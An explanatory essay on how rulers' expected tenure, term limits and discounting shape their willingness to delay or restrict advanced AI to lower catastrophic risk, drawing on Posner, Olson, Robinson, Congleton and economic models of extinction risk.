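# Leaders' time horizons, term limits and patience about catastrophic AI risk

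## What a leader's time horizon is and why it might matter for AI risk

A leader's time horizon is how far into the future he gives real weight to consequences when making decisions. Many economists and political scientists think it depends on how long he expects to stay in power, so a leader who expects to leave soon neglects dangers that arrive later. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge who also wrote on law and economics, applied this idea to disasters large enough to end civilisation. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) argued that such risks get far less attention than they deserve. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006), he wrote that this is partly because politicians with limited terms are "likely to discount low risk disaster possibilities steeply", since inaction will do little harm to their careers if they will probably have left office before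 anything happens.

The same reasoning seems to favour rulers who never have to leave office. A term limit legally caps how long or how often one person may hold an office, and on this view a ruler without one should be able to plan for decades. The economist Mancur Olson based a theory of autocracy on a version of this idea. China became a current example in 2018, when it removed the two-term limit on its presidency.

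Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or comparable harm. Governments that want to lower it may have to give up something now, such as faster deployment or a military advantage, for a benefit that comes later and that nobody will see if the policy works. "Patience" here means willingness to accept such a sacrifice or delay. Posner did not apply his argument to AI. According to Parson's (2007) review, *The Big One*, Posner's 2004 book mentioned super-intelligent machines that attack or enslave humans, then set them aside because they would need decades of further science. The book concentrated on asteroid strikes, a particle-accelerator accident, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson, a law professor, was persuaded that these four risks should be taken more seriously, but found the cost-benefit framework meant to unite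 them thin and unevenly applied.

Posner explains his reasoning about politicians most simply in *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a Project Syndicate column he wrote a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. Suppose a tsunami of that size comes once a century on average and kills 250,000 people. That is an average of 2,500 deaths a year, many of which could be prevented at moderate cost with sirens, telephone warnings and lessons for coastal residents. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one such tsunami is about 10% over ten years and 63% over a hundred. A politician who pays for sirens during his term will therefore probably have left office before they save any lives.

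The column's argument is based only on incentives, and it doesn't compare leaders who served short and long terms. It also lists other causes of neglect, which abolishing term limits would not address: officials have too many risks to attend to and ignore those below some threshold; small countries wait for large ones to pay; poor countries often have weak or corrupt governments; and people everywhere tend to dismiss low probabilities.

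### The hazard of losing office

Posner returned to the subject after the 2011 Japanese earthquake, in a post that considered a politician with a five-year horizon and a catastrophe with a 1% annual probability (Becker-Posner Archive, 2011). Over five years the chance of disaster is about 4.9%, which the politician must weigh against higher taxes or cuts to services that his constituents enjoy today. Under a fixed horizon like this, however, the fifth year counts in full while the sixth doesn't count at all.

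A smoother description uses the hazard of losing office, which is the probability *h* that a leader loses power in a given year. Suppose *h* is the same every year. The chance that he is still in office *T* years from now is then (1 − *h*)^*T*, because he has to survive *T* years, each with probability 1 − *h*. The chance that he loses power in exactly year *k* is *h*(1 − *h*)^(*k* − 1), which makes his expected remaining tenure 1/*h* years. If he values a benefit only when he is still in office to enjoy it, (1 − *h*)^*T* is also the weight he puts on a benefit *T* years away.

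| Yearly hazard | Expected remaining tenure | Weight on office benefits 4 years away | Weight on office benefits 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 years | 81% | 60% |
| 25% | about 4 years | 32% | 6% |

For a benefit one year away, the secure leader's weight is 95% and the insecure leader's is 75%, a fairly small gap. At four years the secure leader gives the benefit about two and a half times as much weight as the insecure one does, and at ten years more than ten times as much. How much tenure matters therefore depends heavily on when the danger is due, and people disagree widely about when AI might become catastrophically dangerous. If that is two years away, the weights are about 90% and 56%, so the insecure leader has clearly less reason to worry than the secure one but still has a good deal at stake.

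Leaders may care less about later years because of impatience as well as hazard. Economists express impatience as a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a person puts on a benefit one year later compared with the same benefit now. With a discount factor *d*, the weight on year *T* becomes *d*^*T* × (1 − *h*)^*T*. If both leaders in the table have a discount factor of 0.97, the secure leader's weight at ten years falls to 44% and the insecure leader's to 4%. But a secure leader who is impatient can still put little weight on later years. With a discount factor of 0.8, his weight at ten years drops to about 6%, close to the insecure leader's.

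Even a secure ruler would probably leave office before Posner's catastrophe struck. If the annual risk is 1% and the leader is sure to serve the present year, the chance that the disaster strikes while he is in power is about 4% when his yearly chance of losing office is 25%, and about 17% when it is 5%. Longer tenure roughly quadruples his exposure, but a slow, steady risk of this kind still falls mostly on his successors.

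The constant hazard is a simplification that fits elected leaders under term limits badly. A lame duck is an elected leader who cannot be re-elected after the current term. For example, an American president starting a second term is nearly certain to be in office three years later and certain to be out in five. His expected remaining tenure is about four years, the same as for a leader with a 25% yearly hazard, but his weights stay close to 100% until the day he leaves and then drop to zero.

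### Office, lifespan and concern for successors

The arithmetic so far covers only the benefits of holding office. But most leaders who lose power go on living, usually in the country they governed, and many have children there. In ordinary use, "time horizon" can mean how long a leader expects to govern, how long he expects to live, or whether he cares what happens to people after he is gone. These can have opposing effects on how much catastrophic risk he is willing to accept.

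A term-limited president of 55 with two years left in office may live another two or three decades. A ruler for life aged 80 has fewer years left. *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Clague, Keefer and colleagues, 1996), a study of how rulers' security affects their treatment of property, cites American life tables in which a man of 80 can expect to live more than five further years. If a disaster would kill everyone, including former presidents, the younger man has more of his own life at stake despite having less time left in power.

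Posner's mechanism depends on politicians' concern for their careers, and a politician can be blamed for a disaster only if voters, journalists and courts survive it. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), by the law professor Eric Johnson, quotes Posner's sentence about steep discounting in discussing a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory that critics said had a tiny chance of destroying the Earth. Johnson observes that nobody would be left to hold hearings. Fear of blame therefore gives no leader a reason to prevent extinction, however long he serves. His remaining reasons are the value he puts on his own life, his future in power and other people. Fear of blame does give leaders a reason to prevent smaller disasters, which might kill millions but leave institutions standing, though the reason is weaker if the harm stays hidden for years. Johnson makes that point about experiments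 whose damage might surface long after the politicians who allowed them had left office.

Concern for others can extend a leader's time horizon well beyond their tenure or lifespan. Clague and colleagues expect an autocrat who hopes to found a dynasty to be especially careful of his country's future income. Elected politicians may care about their party, their reputation or their grandchildren, and they may also take a long view because their voters do. Posner doubted this last possibility in a passage about an earthquake, excerpted in The Dish's *The Politics Of Unlikely Disasters* (2011). He argued that the elderly cling to social benefits paid for by the young, including their own descendants. A post about the same earthquake on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy pointed instead to ignorance, saying that most voters know little about disaster policy and do not notice when an incumbent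 fails to prepare. Better information might help voters who care about their grandchildren and have not noticed the danger, but it would do little for those who have noticed and prefer their pensions.

The length of a leader's tenure stops mattering for consequences that are far enough away. *Policymaking for Posterity*, a paper on choices whose effects run over several decades or centuries, starts from the observation that people alive today will not be there to bear the very long-run consequences. A leader who serves thirty years instead of eight still won't live to see the twenty-third century. If permanent loss of human control would be terrible mainly for future generations, then the leader's concern for those generations matters most, and adding or removing a term limit does not directly change that concern.

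### How researchers measure a horizon

Researchers can't observe a leader's time horizon directly, so they use proxies. The oldest and easiest is the number of years the leader has already served, but this doesn't show how many years remain. A president in the seventh of eight permitted years has served longer than a newcomer but has less time left.

Clague and colleagues defend using years served to measure the time horizons of autocrats, who have no fixed timetable for leaving office. They argue that an autocrat is strong when each officer obeys because he expects the others to obey, and that this expectation strengthens with time. They checked the idea against coups between 1948 and 1982. For each year of tenure, they calculated the share of autocrats reaching that year who fell to a coup during it, and they made a similar calculation for failed attempts. The probability of an attempt,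 successful or not, was 32% in an autocrat's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. On this evidence, an autocrat who has ruled for ten years can usually expect more remaining years in power than one who has just seized it.

They use the logarithm of years served because the danger falls fastest at the start, so going from one year to four counts about five times as much as going from ten to thirteen. The logarithm also limits the distortion from very old rulers, such as Franco in Spain and Banda in Malawi, for whom another year in office hardly signals a longer future. For democracies they use the age of the democratic system, since an individual leader's tenure there is a poor indicator of whether property is safe.

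The coup figures support using an autocrat's years in office as a rough forecast of his security, but they don't show why long-serving autocrats are safer. Each ruler may grow more secure as his officers get used to him, or weak rulers may fall early, leaving only the strong to be counted. The forecast works in either case, but the difference matters for the claim that security makes rulers patient. Whatever kept the survivors in power (skill, oil money, peaceful neighbours) may also have shaped their policies, and patient policies may themselves have helped keep them in power. Long service can also be misleading. Clague and colleagues note that incentives change drastically once people expect a regime to collapse, however long it has lasted.

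A predicted hazard is instead an estimate of a leader's chance of losing office in the coming year. The researcher calculates it by fitting a statistical model to past exits from power, using facts such as the leader's age, economic growth and recent coups. This can identify a long-standing regime that is close to falling. But growth and unrest also affect policy directly, so a government that cuts long-term spending in a recession may be short of money rather than more short-sighted. Leaders also act on their own estimates of their chances, which may reflect things the model leaves out, such as a medical diagnosis or a general's loyalty.

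Term-limit status avoids the forecasting problem by comparing leaders who may stand again with lame ducks. The law fixes the date of departure, at least where leaders obey it. But a final term both shortens a leader's future in office and frees him from the next election. Posner's politician neglects the sirens partly because voters want the money spent on something else. A lame duck no longer needs those voters, so he might be more willing to pay for a distant benefit even though his tenure is shorter. He has also won at least one more election than a first-term leader, and he may be more capable or experienced. Any of these factors could explain a difference between the two groups.

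Lotteries are the best way to deal with such differences between people. Some legislatures have assigned long and short terms to their members by lot, so the members with long terms should resemble the others in ability, party and how safe their seats are. But these lotteries cover only legislators, whose terms differ by a few years and who share power with many colleagues, so they don't show how a head of government would behave with twenty years in office ahead.

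The evidence on leaders and catastrophic AI risk therefore has to be pieced together from several kinds of source. Formal models can show which assumptions make a secure ruler careful and which make him reckless. Historical cases can show that rulers have blocked new technology to protect their own position, though not how often. Lotteries that assign term lengths give the cleanest estimates of how a longer term changes a politician's behaviour. Studies of last terms add presidents and governors, but they mix the effect of tenure with the effect of no longer facing voters. Cross-country data cover the long-ruling autocrats whom both methods miss, but they rely on years served, with all the difficulties of that measure. In China, the law on term limits changed on a known date in 2018, but this is a single case and much else has changed there since. The record of treaties bears on whether one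 leader's caution survives his successor, and the record of independent agencies bears on whether a country can be patient when its leader is not. What leaders have done about AI is the most direct evidence, but there is the least of it because few of them have yet had to choose.

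## The stationary bandit argument

The best-known argument that security makes rulers careful comes from Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wanted to explain why large societies have governments. Everyone gains from public order, but in a country of a million people, each person who helps establish it bears the full burden of his effort and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Bands of hunter-gatherers can keep the peace by agreement because each family's share of the gain is large. In bigger populations, Olson argued, order came from men with armies who found that ruling people paid better than raiding them.

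Olson starts with roving bandits, who take everything they can and move on. Farmers who expect to lose the whole harvest have little reason to plant, so there is soon little to steal. If one bandit leader seizes a district, keeps the others out and takes only a regular share of the harvest, the farmers grow more, and his share is worth more than all of a tiny harvest. He also has a reason to stop anyone else from robbing or killing his taxpayers, and to pay for anything that raises his tax revenue by more than it costs. Olson called this ruler a stationary bandit. He got the idea while reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who was known for suppressing bandits. Warlords taxed heavily and pocketed much of the money, but most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits.

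The settled ruler has what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in the whole society's output large enough that harming it harms him. Olson had found a similar idea in a study of a poor village in southern Italy, where a monarchist compared the king to the owner of a house: "when the wiring is wrong, he fixes it." Olson agreed that the ruler gains from repairs, but pointed out that he also charges the highest rent he can get on everything in the country, including his subjects' labour.

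### Why a short tenure leads to confiscation

A ruler gains from his subjects' future output only if he is still in power to tax it. Olson's rule is that an autocrat who expects a brief tenure should seize any asset that would yield less in tax over that tenure than its total value. For example, a factory worth 100 that yields 8 a year in tax takes 12.5 years to yield 100. A ruler who counts all years equally will spare it only if he expects to stay in power longer than that.

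If a ruler's chance of losing office is the same every year, he gains by taking the factory when that chance is above 8%. A ruler with a 5% chance expects 20 more years in office and 160 in tax, so he leaves the factory alone. A ruler with a 20% chance expects five years and 40 in tax, so he gains 60 more by taking it. He also gains by repudiating his debts and printing money to spend, since much of the damage comes later.

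If the ruler with the 5% hazard is also impatient, with a discount factor of 0.97, the tax he expects is worth only about 102 to him today, barely enough to stop him from seizing the factory. At 0.95 it is worth about 82, and he seizes it. The example ignores that other owners would invest less after seeing the factory taken. This gives a secure ruler another reason not to seize it, but it matters little to one who is about to leave.

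A known departure date makes things worse if nobody can restrain the ruler. A ruler certain to leave in 20 years could tax the factory for most of that time and seize it just before he goes. He might sincerely promise today to respect property but no longer want to keep the promise near the end, a problem economists call time inconsistency. Owners who foresaw this would stop investing well before the date. Olson thought that no autocrat's promises are fully credible, since an autocrat by definition can overrule any judge.

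### How large a stake the ruler has

McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, a paper first published in 1996, turned the argument into a formal model. Comerford and Dzido (2025), in *Can autocracies save climate?*, set out its equations. The autocrat chooses a tax rate *t* and an amount *G* to spend on a public good, such as flood defences, so as to maximise

*t* × *r*(*t*) × *Y*(*G*) − *G*.

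Here *Y*(*G*) is what the country could produce with *G* units of the public good if taxes did no harm, and *r*(*t*) is the fraction of it that remains after taxes weaken people's incentives to work and invest. He raises the tax rate until a further increase would shrink output so much that he would collect no more. He then spends on the public good until the last unit of spending brings him one unit of extra tax.

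Suppose the bandit takes 40% of output, and each unit of flood defences costs him 1 unit of output. The first unit of defences adds 5 units of output, the second adds 4, the third 2.5, the fourth 2 and the fifth 1.5. He stops after the third, which brings him 0.4 × 2.5 = 1, equal to its cost. The country as a whole would gain from the fourth and fifth units, but they would bring him only 0.8 and 0.6.

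A longer horizon would not persuade the autocrat to build the flood defences. Comerford and Dzido point out that McGuire and Olson already assume he plans far ahead, since otherwise he would seize his subjects' capital. He underfunds the defences even though he expects to be in power when the flood comes, because 60% of the loss will fall on other people.

An elected government can have a larger stake in national output, because the majority behind it earns wages and profits as well as controlling taxes. In Olson's example, a majority earns three-fifths of national income and transfers another fifth to itself. It then receives four-fifths of any increase in output, so it would fund public goods until the last unit of spending added only 1.25 units of output. But Olson warns that many real democracies fall far short of this. A lobby that represents 1% of a country's income has no reason to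 stop seeking favours until they cost society a hundred times what the lobby gains.

Suppose a decision-maker cares only about his share of output, and only while he is in office. He then values preventing a future loss at his share of it multiplied by the chance that he will still be in office when it would occur. The table shows how much damage a unit of spending today must prevent ten years from now before he will pay for it.

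| Share of output | No chance of losing office | 5% yearly hazard | 25% yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 units | 4.2 units | 44 units |
| 80% | 1.25 units | 2.1 units | 22 units |

Tenure matters a great deal. At a 25% hazard of losing office, even the decision-maker with the larger stake turns down precautions that would save his country twenty times their cost. But a ruler with a 40% share turns down precautions that would save twice their cost even when he is certain to stay in office, so extending his rule cannot change that.

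Lost output is also a poor measure of what a disaster destroys. Posner's tsunami sirens would mostly save coastal residents, and a ruler who cares only about revenue loses little when poor people die. He also has no stake in other countries' output. If he takes 40% of the income of a country that produces 5% of the world's output, he has a 2% stake in the world's output, and he will pay for a precaution only if it saves the world at least 50 times what it costs. Elected governments neglect foreigners for the same reason. An AI disaster could easily cross borders, so a government that cared only about its revenue would underspend on preventing one, however long its leader expected to serve.

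Olson thought that autocrats harm society mostly through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory. If a ruler expected advanced AI to bring him these things, he might count the gains in full but count most of the danger to his subjects only in proportion to the share of their income he takes in tax.

### Succession and the case for democracy

Olson wrote that many autocrats have had short horizons, at least at times, and that confiscations and debased coinages are almost too common in history to count. He did not conclude that countries should want rulers for life. Succession is part of the problem. An absolute ruler cannot allow any institution strong enough to install his successor, because it would also be strong enough to remove him, so nobody can be sure what will happen when he dies. Olson thought this helped explain why hereditary monarchy was so common, even though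 a king's son is almost never the most talented candidate. An obvious heir makes a succession crisis less likely and also lengthens the king's own horizon. War can shorten a ruler's horizon too. If he may soon lose a province, he has reason to strip it now, even if he expects to keep his throne.

Poor countries can grow very fast under a strong dictator with unusually good policies, but Olson thought such growth lasts only one or two reigns. He knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had all respected their subjects' property. He argued that the countries that have prospered across generations are stable democracies, even though their leaders' horizons are "perhaps even shorter than those of the typical autocrat." Courts that can make a president leave office can also make his government respect contracts, so people in these countries set up trusts for their great-grandchildren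 even though each leader will be gone in a few years.

Olson's case for democracy answers the fear of confiscation well, because the courts only have to stop the government from taking things. To prevent a disaster, a government usually has to act, for example by building a sea wall or forbidding a profitable activity before it has hurt anyone. Courts that protect property do not make the government act, and strong property rights may make a dangerous factory harder to close. Olson's argument therefore applies to catastrophic risk only where a lasting body is responsible for prevention.

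Polishchuk and Syunyaev (2014), in *Ruling Elites' Rotation and Asset Ownership*, argue that turnover can directly improve a ruler's incentives. A ruler who owns businesses and expects to lose power will want courts that treat him fairly afterwards, whereas one who expects to stay can exempt himself and his friends from bad rules. In their model, two elite groups alternate in power and changes to property rules take effect only after a delay, so the group in power chooses rules that it may have to live under later. It would lose this reason to choose fair rules if its successor could rewrite them immediately. By the same reasoning, a leader who will soon be a private citizen might want AI safety rules that protect private citizens, provided that the next leader cannot quickly repeal them.

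### When good policy threatens the ruler

In Olson's account, a secure ruler wants his country to be productive because he takes a share of what it produces. Robinson (2001), in *When is a State Predatory?*, objects that the policies which make a country richer can also help the ruler's opponents remove him. He models an elite that decides how much to invest in infrastructure. Roads raise output, but they also make it easier for people outside the elite to organise, so each unit of investment raises the chance that the elite will lose power. The elite stops investing when

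its share of the extra output = 1 + (discount factor × rise in the chance of losing power × what losing power would cost it).

Without the term in brackets, this is McGuire and Olson's condition. That term grows with the value the elite places on future years in power, so a longer horizon can make policy worse. Suppose a road costs a ruler 1, brings him 1.5 in revenue and raises his chance of losing power by two percentage points. If he values his remaining years in power at 20, the added risk is an expected loss of 0.4, and he builds the road. If he expects to rule for decades and values those years at 50, the expected loss is 1, and he doesn't build it.

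In Robinson's basic model, an elite that cares more about the future always invests less. That result depends partly on his assumption that infrastructure lasts for only one period. When he lets the benefits carry over into the next period, a patient elite also has more reason to build. He treats which effect is stronger as an empirical question.

Some long-serving dictators seem to have reasoned this way about roads. Mobutu, who ruled Zaire from 1965 to 1997, thought infrastructure would help citizens organise against him. The country had about 90,000 miles of road at independence, and only about 6,000 were left by the late 1970s. Rafael Trujillo avoided building roads to country villages, even though he eventually controlled about 85% of the Dominican economy and so, by Olson's reasoning, should have managed it very well. In Nicaragua, the Somoza family ruled from 1937 to 1979 and came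 to own about a third of the economy. Income per person grew by 0.8% a year, the slowest rate in Latin America. Robinson found no sign that the rulers of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had personal stakes nearly this large while those economies were growing rapidly.

In a passage excerpted by Econlib (2014), Acemoglu and Robinson argue that institutions which encourage growth may also redistribute income and power, leaving a dictator worse off. They offer this as a reason why Mobutu, who bought castles in Europe, did not make his country prosperous, though taxing a prosperous country would presumably have paid for more castles.

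Robinson's cases show that a long reign and a huge stake are not enough to produce good policy. Because he picked notorious examples, they can't be used to estimate how often security makes rulers worse. He also acknowledges that a dictator who lasted for decades may have expected to fall at any moment, and so had a short horizon. But he points to histories of the Duvaliers in Haiti and the Somozas that describe their regimes as entirely secure for many years.

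The objection applies to disaster precautions that could help a ruler's opponents. A telephone network that carries tsunami warnings can also be used to organize protests, whereas a sea wall gives opponents no help. With AI, a ruler might accept safety tests that his own officials control but refuse to allow independent inspectors or let engineers report problems publicly. By Robinson's reasoning, a ruler who stood to lose more years in power would refuse more firmly.

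### Pollution control and the purchase of survival

Pollution control is a closer parallel to catastrophic risk than roads are, because its costs come early and its benefits later. Congleton (1992), in *Political Institutions and Pollution Control*, compared the environmental rules an autocrat would choose with those preferred by the median voter, the person in the middle of the electorate whose vote decides the outcome. As Comerford and Dzido describe the model, the first rules raise national income, for example by improving health, but beyond some point further rules reduce it. The autocrat receives a larger share of national income than the median voter, so he loses more from each rule past that point. Congleton also assumes that the autocrat has a shorter horizon and so cares less about the later benefits. For both reasons, the autocrat chooses weaker rules than the median voter would.

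In McGuire and Olson's model, a ruler who takes a large share of national income protects his subjects more, but in Congleton's model he protects them less. The difference arises because flood defences raise income, which the ruler can tax, whereas strict pollution rules reduce income in exchange for clean air, which benefits him no more than anyone else. If a rule costs the country 100 units of income, a ruler with a 40% share loses 40, while an ordinary citizen loses a tiny fraction of one for roughly the same gain in health. Slowing AI development would resemble the pollution rule, because the country would forgo some growth to lower a risk of death that the ruler shares with everybody, and he would bear an unusually large part of the cost. A very rich ruler may be willing to pay more for his own safety, which would partly offset this.

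Congleton tested his theory and found that political institutions, rather than resource endowments, largely determined environmental regulation. The finding doesn't show how much of the difference between autocracies and democracies comes from autocrats' time horizons, because he assumes that autocrats also have more income to lose. An autocrat who was sure of ruling for life would still have that income at stake.

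Comerford and Dzido modeled climate policy under an autocracy and a democracy with the same time horizon. Both discount the future by about 2% a year and differ only in how much the government cares about its citizens' consumption. The autocrat sets a tax rate of 50% and the democracy 25%. By 2100 the autocracy has emitted 29% less carbon in total, but only because it is poorer. It invests less in both clean and dirty production and emits about 30% more per unit of output. Many of the parameters are arbitrary, so the directions of these effects are more informative than their sizes. An autocracy could reduce AI risk in the same unintended way, by being too poor to build the most dangerous systems.

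In Congleton's model, an autocrat cannot affect how long he stays in power. Klick (2002), in *Autocrats and the Environment or It's Easy Being Green*, argues that real autocrats can, and that a ruler may give up some income to extend his rule. High environmental standards help him do this because they placate people without giving them resources they could use in a revolution. In Klick's model the autocrat therefore sets higher standards than more democratic governments, and Klick presents some empirical evidence for this. *Limited Autocracy* (Klick 2002) extends the idea to elected politicians, who also risk removal if they exploit their position too much.

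Robinson and Klick both expect a ruler to sacrifice national income for his own security. They reach opposite conclusions about public goods because roads, unlike clean air, help opponents organise. Klick's argument also depends on the ruler looking ahead, since one who cared only about this year would not give up income for extra years in office.

There is good evidence that pollution can endanger an autocrat. *Environmental Pollution and Authoritarian Politics* (2023), a study of communist East Germany, separated the effect of pollution from that of other local conditions by using thermal inversions, in which a layer of warm air traps smoke near the ground. It found that pollution caused people to express dissatisfaction with the regime, individually and collectively. This supports Klick's premise, though a government can respond to discontent with repression instead of cleaner air.

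Unlike smoke, however, many catastrophic risks produce nothing people would notice until it is too late. A ruler gains little security by preventing a disaster that his subjects don't fear. If he restricts AI to keep them content, he will probably start with harms they can already see, such as lost jobs or fraud, and those restrictions may do little to prevent a loss of human control. If the public came to fear that outcome too, guarding against it could make him more secure, and a ruler who cared about his later years in power would have more reason to make the sacrifice.

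## Formal models of tenure and catastrophic risk

Under Olson's rule about confiscation, a ruler weighs seizing a factory today against taxing it for years. A ruler who can deploy a powerful technology now, or wait until engineers have made it safer, faces much the same choice. The model below shows how long a ruler would have to expect to stay in power before waiting was better for him than deploying now. It is an original illustration, not a published result, and its numbers are arbitrary.

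### Deploying now or waiting four years

Suppose the ruler cares only about holding office, which is worth 1 a year to him. If he deploys the technology now, office becomes worth 1.5 a year, perhaps because he has more revenue or a stronger army, but there is a 10% chance of an immediate catastrophe that leaves him with nothing. If he waits four years, he gets 1 a year in the meantime, and the chance of catastrophe when he deploys falls to 2%.

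Let *b* be his yearly discount factor multiplied by his chance of staying in office for another year. A benefit *T* years away then has a weight of *b*^*T*, and 1 a year for as long as he rules is worth 1/(1 − *b*). The first four years make up a fraction 1 − *b*^4 of that total, and all the later years make up *b*^4. Deploying now is therefore better for him if

0.9 × 1.5 > (1 − *b*^4) + *b*^4 × 0.98 × 1.5.

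The left side is 1.35 for every ruler. The right side rises with *b*, because a ruler who expects to be in office in four years gets more from the safer technology. It is 1.38 when *b* = 0.95, so the ruler waits, but only 1.11 when *b* = 0.70, so he deploys now. The decision changes near *b* = 0.93. For a ruler with no impatience of his own, that means a 7% yearly chance of losing office, or about 14 more years in power on average.

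The secure ruler only slightly prefers to wait. Deploying now is worth 27.0 years of ordinary office to him, and waiting is worth 27.7. If he has a 5% chance of losing office each year and a discount factor of 0.97, his *b* is 0.92 and he deploys. With that discount factor, he would wait only if he expected at least about 24 more years in power.

The length of the delay matters too. In the table, the risk always falls from 10% to 2%, and only the delay varies.

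| Years of waiting needed | Lowest *b* at which the ruler waits | Expected remaining tenure, if he has no impatience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | about 4 years |
| 2 | 0.86 | about 7 years |
| 4 | 0.93 | about 14 years |
| 10 | 0.97 | about 34 years |

Each extra year of delay requires roughly three and a half more years of expected tenure. A leader with four years left might accept a one-year pause for this large a fall in risk, but hardly any ruler could expect to stay in office long enough to accept a ten-year pause. Rulers are also less willing to wait when the technology would add more to the value of office. If it tripled that value, a ruler would have to expect about 31 more years in office to accept the four-year delay. If it added only 10%, no ruler would deploy now, because a 10% chance of losing everything would outweigh the gain.

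### Lame ducks, survivors and rivals

Suppose instead that the ruler is a lame duck who is certain to serve two more years and values them equally. If the gains come at once, deploying is worth 0.9 × 1.5 × 2 = 2.7 to him and waiting is worth 2, so he deploys. If the gains take three years to arrive, they come under his successor. Deploying is then worth only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to him, so he waits.

The timing of the danger also matters. If the gains came at once and the danger only after he had left, deploying would be worth 3 to him, and he would have the strongest reason to hurry. If both came after he had left, he would get 2 either way, and a lobbyist or a wish to be remembered could decide whether he deployed. Economic gains from AI may take years to appear, but a president can take credit for a launch the same day, so in practice a lame duck may have more reason to hurry than the economic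 gains alone would give him.

So far, the ruler loses only his office in a catastrophe. Now suppose it would also kill him and people he cares about, and that he counts this loss as equal to *L* years of ordinary office, whether or not he is still in power. Waiting lowers the chance of that loss by eight percentage points, which is worth 0.08 × *L* years of office to him. For the ruler with *b* = 0.70, deploying was originally worth 0.79 more years of office than waiting, so he too will wait if *L* is above about 10. The loss makes waiting more valuable by the same amount for secure and insecure rulers, so tenure still affects how strongly each prefers to wait, but when *L* is large both of them wait.

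Rivals weaken the case for waiting, because another country or company may deploy a dangerous system in the meantime. If waiting cut the total risk only from 10% to 6%, even the ruler with *b* = 0.95 would deploy, because waiting would be worth 1.33 and deploying 1.35. He would wait only if doing so brought the risk below about 4.7%. He could also lose influence by falling behind. If rivals' progress cut the value of his office by a fifth during the four years, he would deploy even if waiting still reduced the risk to 2%. Long tenure therefore does little to encourage restraint unless the ruler also believes that others will hold back.

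### Does the danger of extinction make people less patient?

People put less weight on the future when something, such as human extinction, might stop them from enjoying it. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude from this that the greater the risk of extinction, the weaker the incentive to prevent it.

In their model, humanity dies out each year with probability *M*. If it survives, each person dies that year with probability *m*, regardless of age. Someone who cares only about himself doesn't mind whether he dies alone or along with everyone else. He will enjoy next year's consumption only if he survives both risks, so his discount factor is (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*). When both risks are small, his discount rate, the percentage by which he marks down each further year, is roughly *M* + *m*.

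Someone who values the consumption of his whole dynasty treats the two risks differently. Births replace the members who die, so the discount factor becomes (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + the birth rate). If births balance deaths, this equals 1 − *M*. Children continue the dynasty after one person's death, but extinction would kill them too. Growiec and Prettner find the same long-run rate for a planner who adds up the welfare of the whole population.

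Suppose the yearly chance of dying individually is 2% and births balance deaths. Their formulas give these weights on consumption 50 years from now:

| Yearly extinction risk | Person who cares only about himself | Person who cares about his dynasty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 35% | 95% |
| 1% | 22% | 61% |

The dynast is much more patient in both rows, but the higher extinction risk cuts the weight in each column by just over a third. These weights depend on what people believe about the risk, and Growiec and Prettner think politicians mostly behave as though the risk were zero.

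The argument works well for projects that pay off slowly while the danger continues. A sea wall that will last two centuries is worth less if everyone may be dead within one century. In the worked model, a separate 3% yearly chance of catastrophe that the ruler could not affect would lower his *b* from 0.95 to 0.92, and he would deploy instead of waiting.

But Growiec and Prettner derive discount rates from a fixed risk, and their model includes no decision about reducing it. They allow one exception to the paradox, for measures that people believe will lower the extinction risk, which people may support. This is a large exception, since a pause in AI development or a safety programme is an attempt to lower that risk. If humanity faces a 1% yearly risk indefinitely, it can expect about 100 more years, and halving the risk raises that to about 200. With a 0.1% risk, halving raises it from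 about 1,000 years to 2,000. In either case, people who valued all those years equally would give up as much as half of each year's value to halve the risk, so the higher risk does not reduce the share they would give up.

The value of removing a one-time danger depends on how safe the world will be afterwards. Removing a 10% chance of extinction adds about 10 years to humanity's expected future if a 1% yearly risk will continue, and about 100 years if the later risk is 0.1% a year. A leader who thinks AI will be dangerous for a few years and then safe therefore has a strong reason to be careful during those years. One who expects new dangers of the same size forever has less of a future to protect. Leaders who are persuaded that extinction is likely, but not that anything would prevent it, could become more reckless.

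*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by the same two economists, models how much consumption a planner would give up for safety. In one version, the extinction risk rises over time but stays so small that it seems almost negligible. The planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid it, especially if AI would make the economy grow quickly, since faster growth leaves more to lose. An impatient planner would give up less because most of the danger comes later.

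Ordinary impatience could matter more than either tenure or extinction. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, while economic models usually assume about 5%. In the worked model, a ruler with a 33% discount rate would deploy now even if he were certain to rule forever. At 5%, he would wait only if he expected about 40 more years in power. The experimental estimates vary enormously, and it isn't clear that people's choices between small sums of money show how a head of government would treat a catastrophe.

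### How much risk growth or longer life is worth

The 50% gain in the worked model is only a guess at what a powerful technology might be worth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023 working paper, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept for the benefits AI could bring. His decision-maker is a planner who counts everyone's welfare, so his answers leave out any distortion from wanting to stay in power.

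In Jones's first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should go ahead. As people become richer, they value their lives more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year. If the yearly risk were 2%, the expected loss would be 12% from the outset, so they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

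How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with a parameter, γ. When γ = 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and society should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. When γ = 2, extra consumption loses its value faster, and wellbeing approaches a ceiling however rich people become. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

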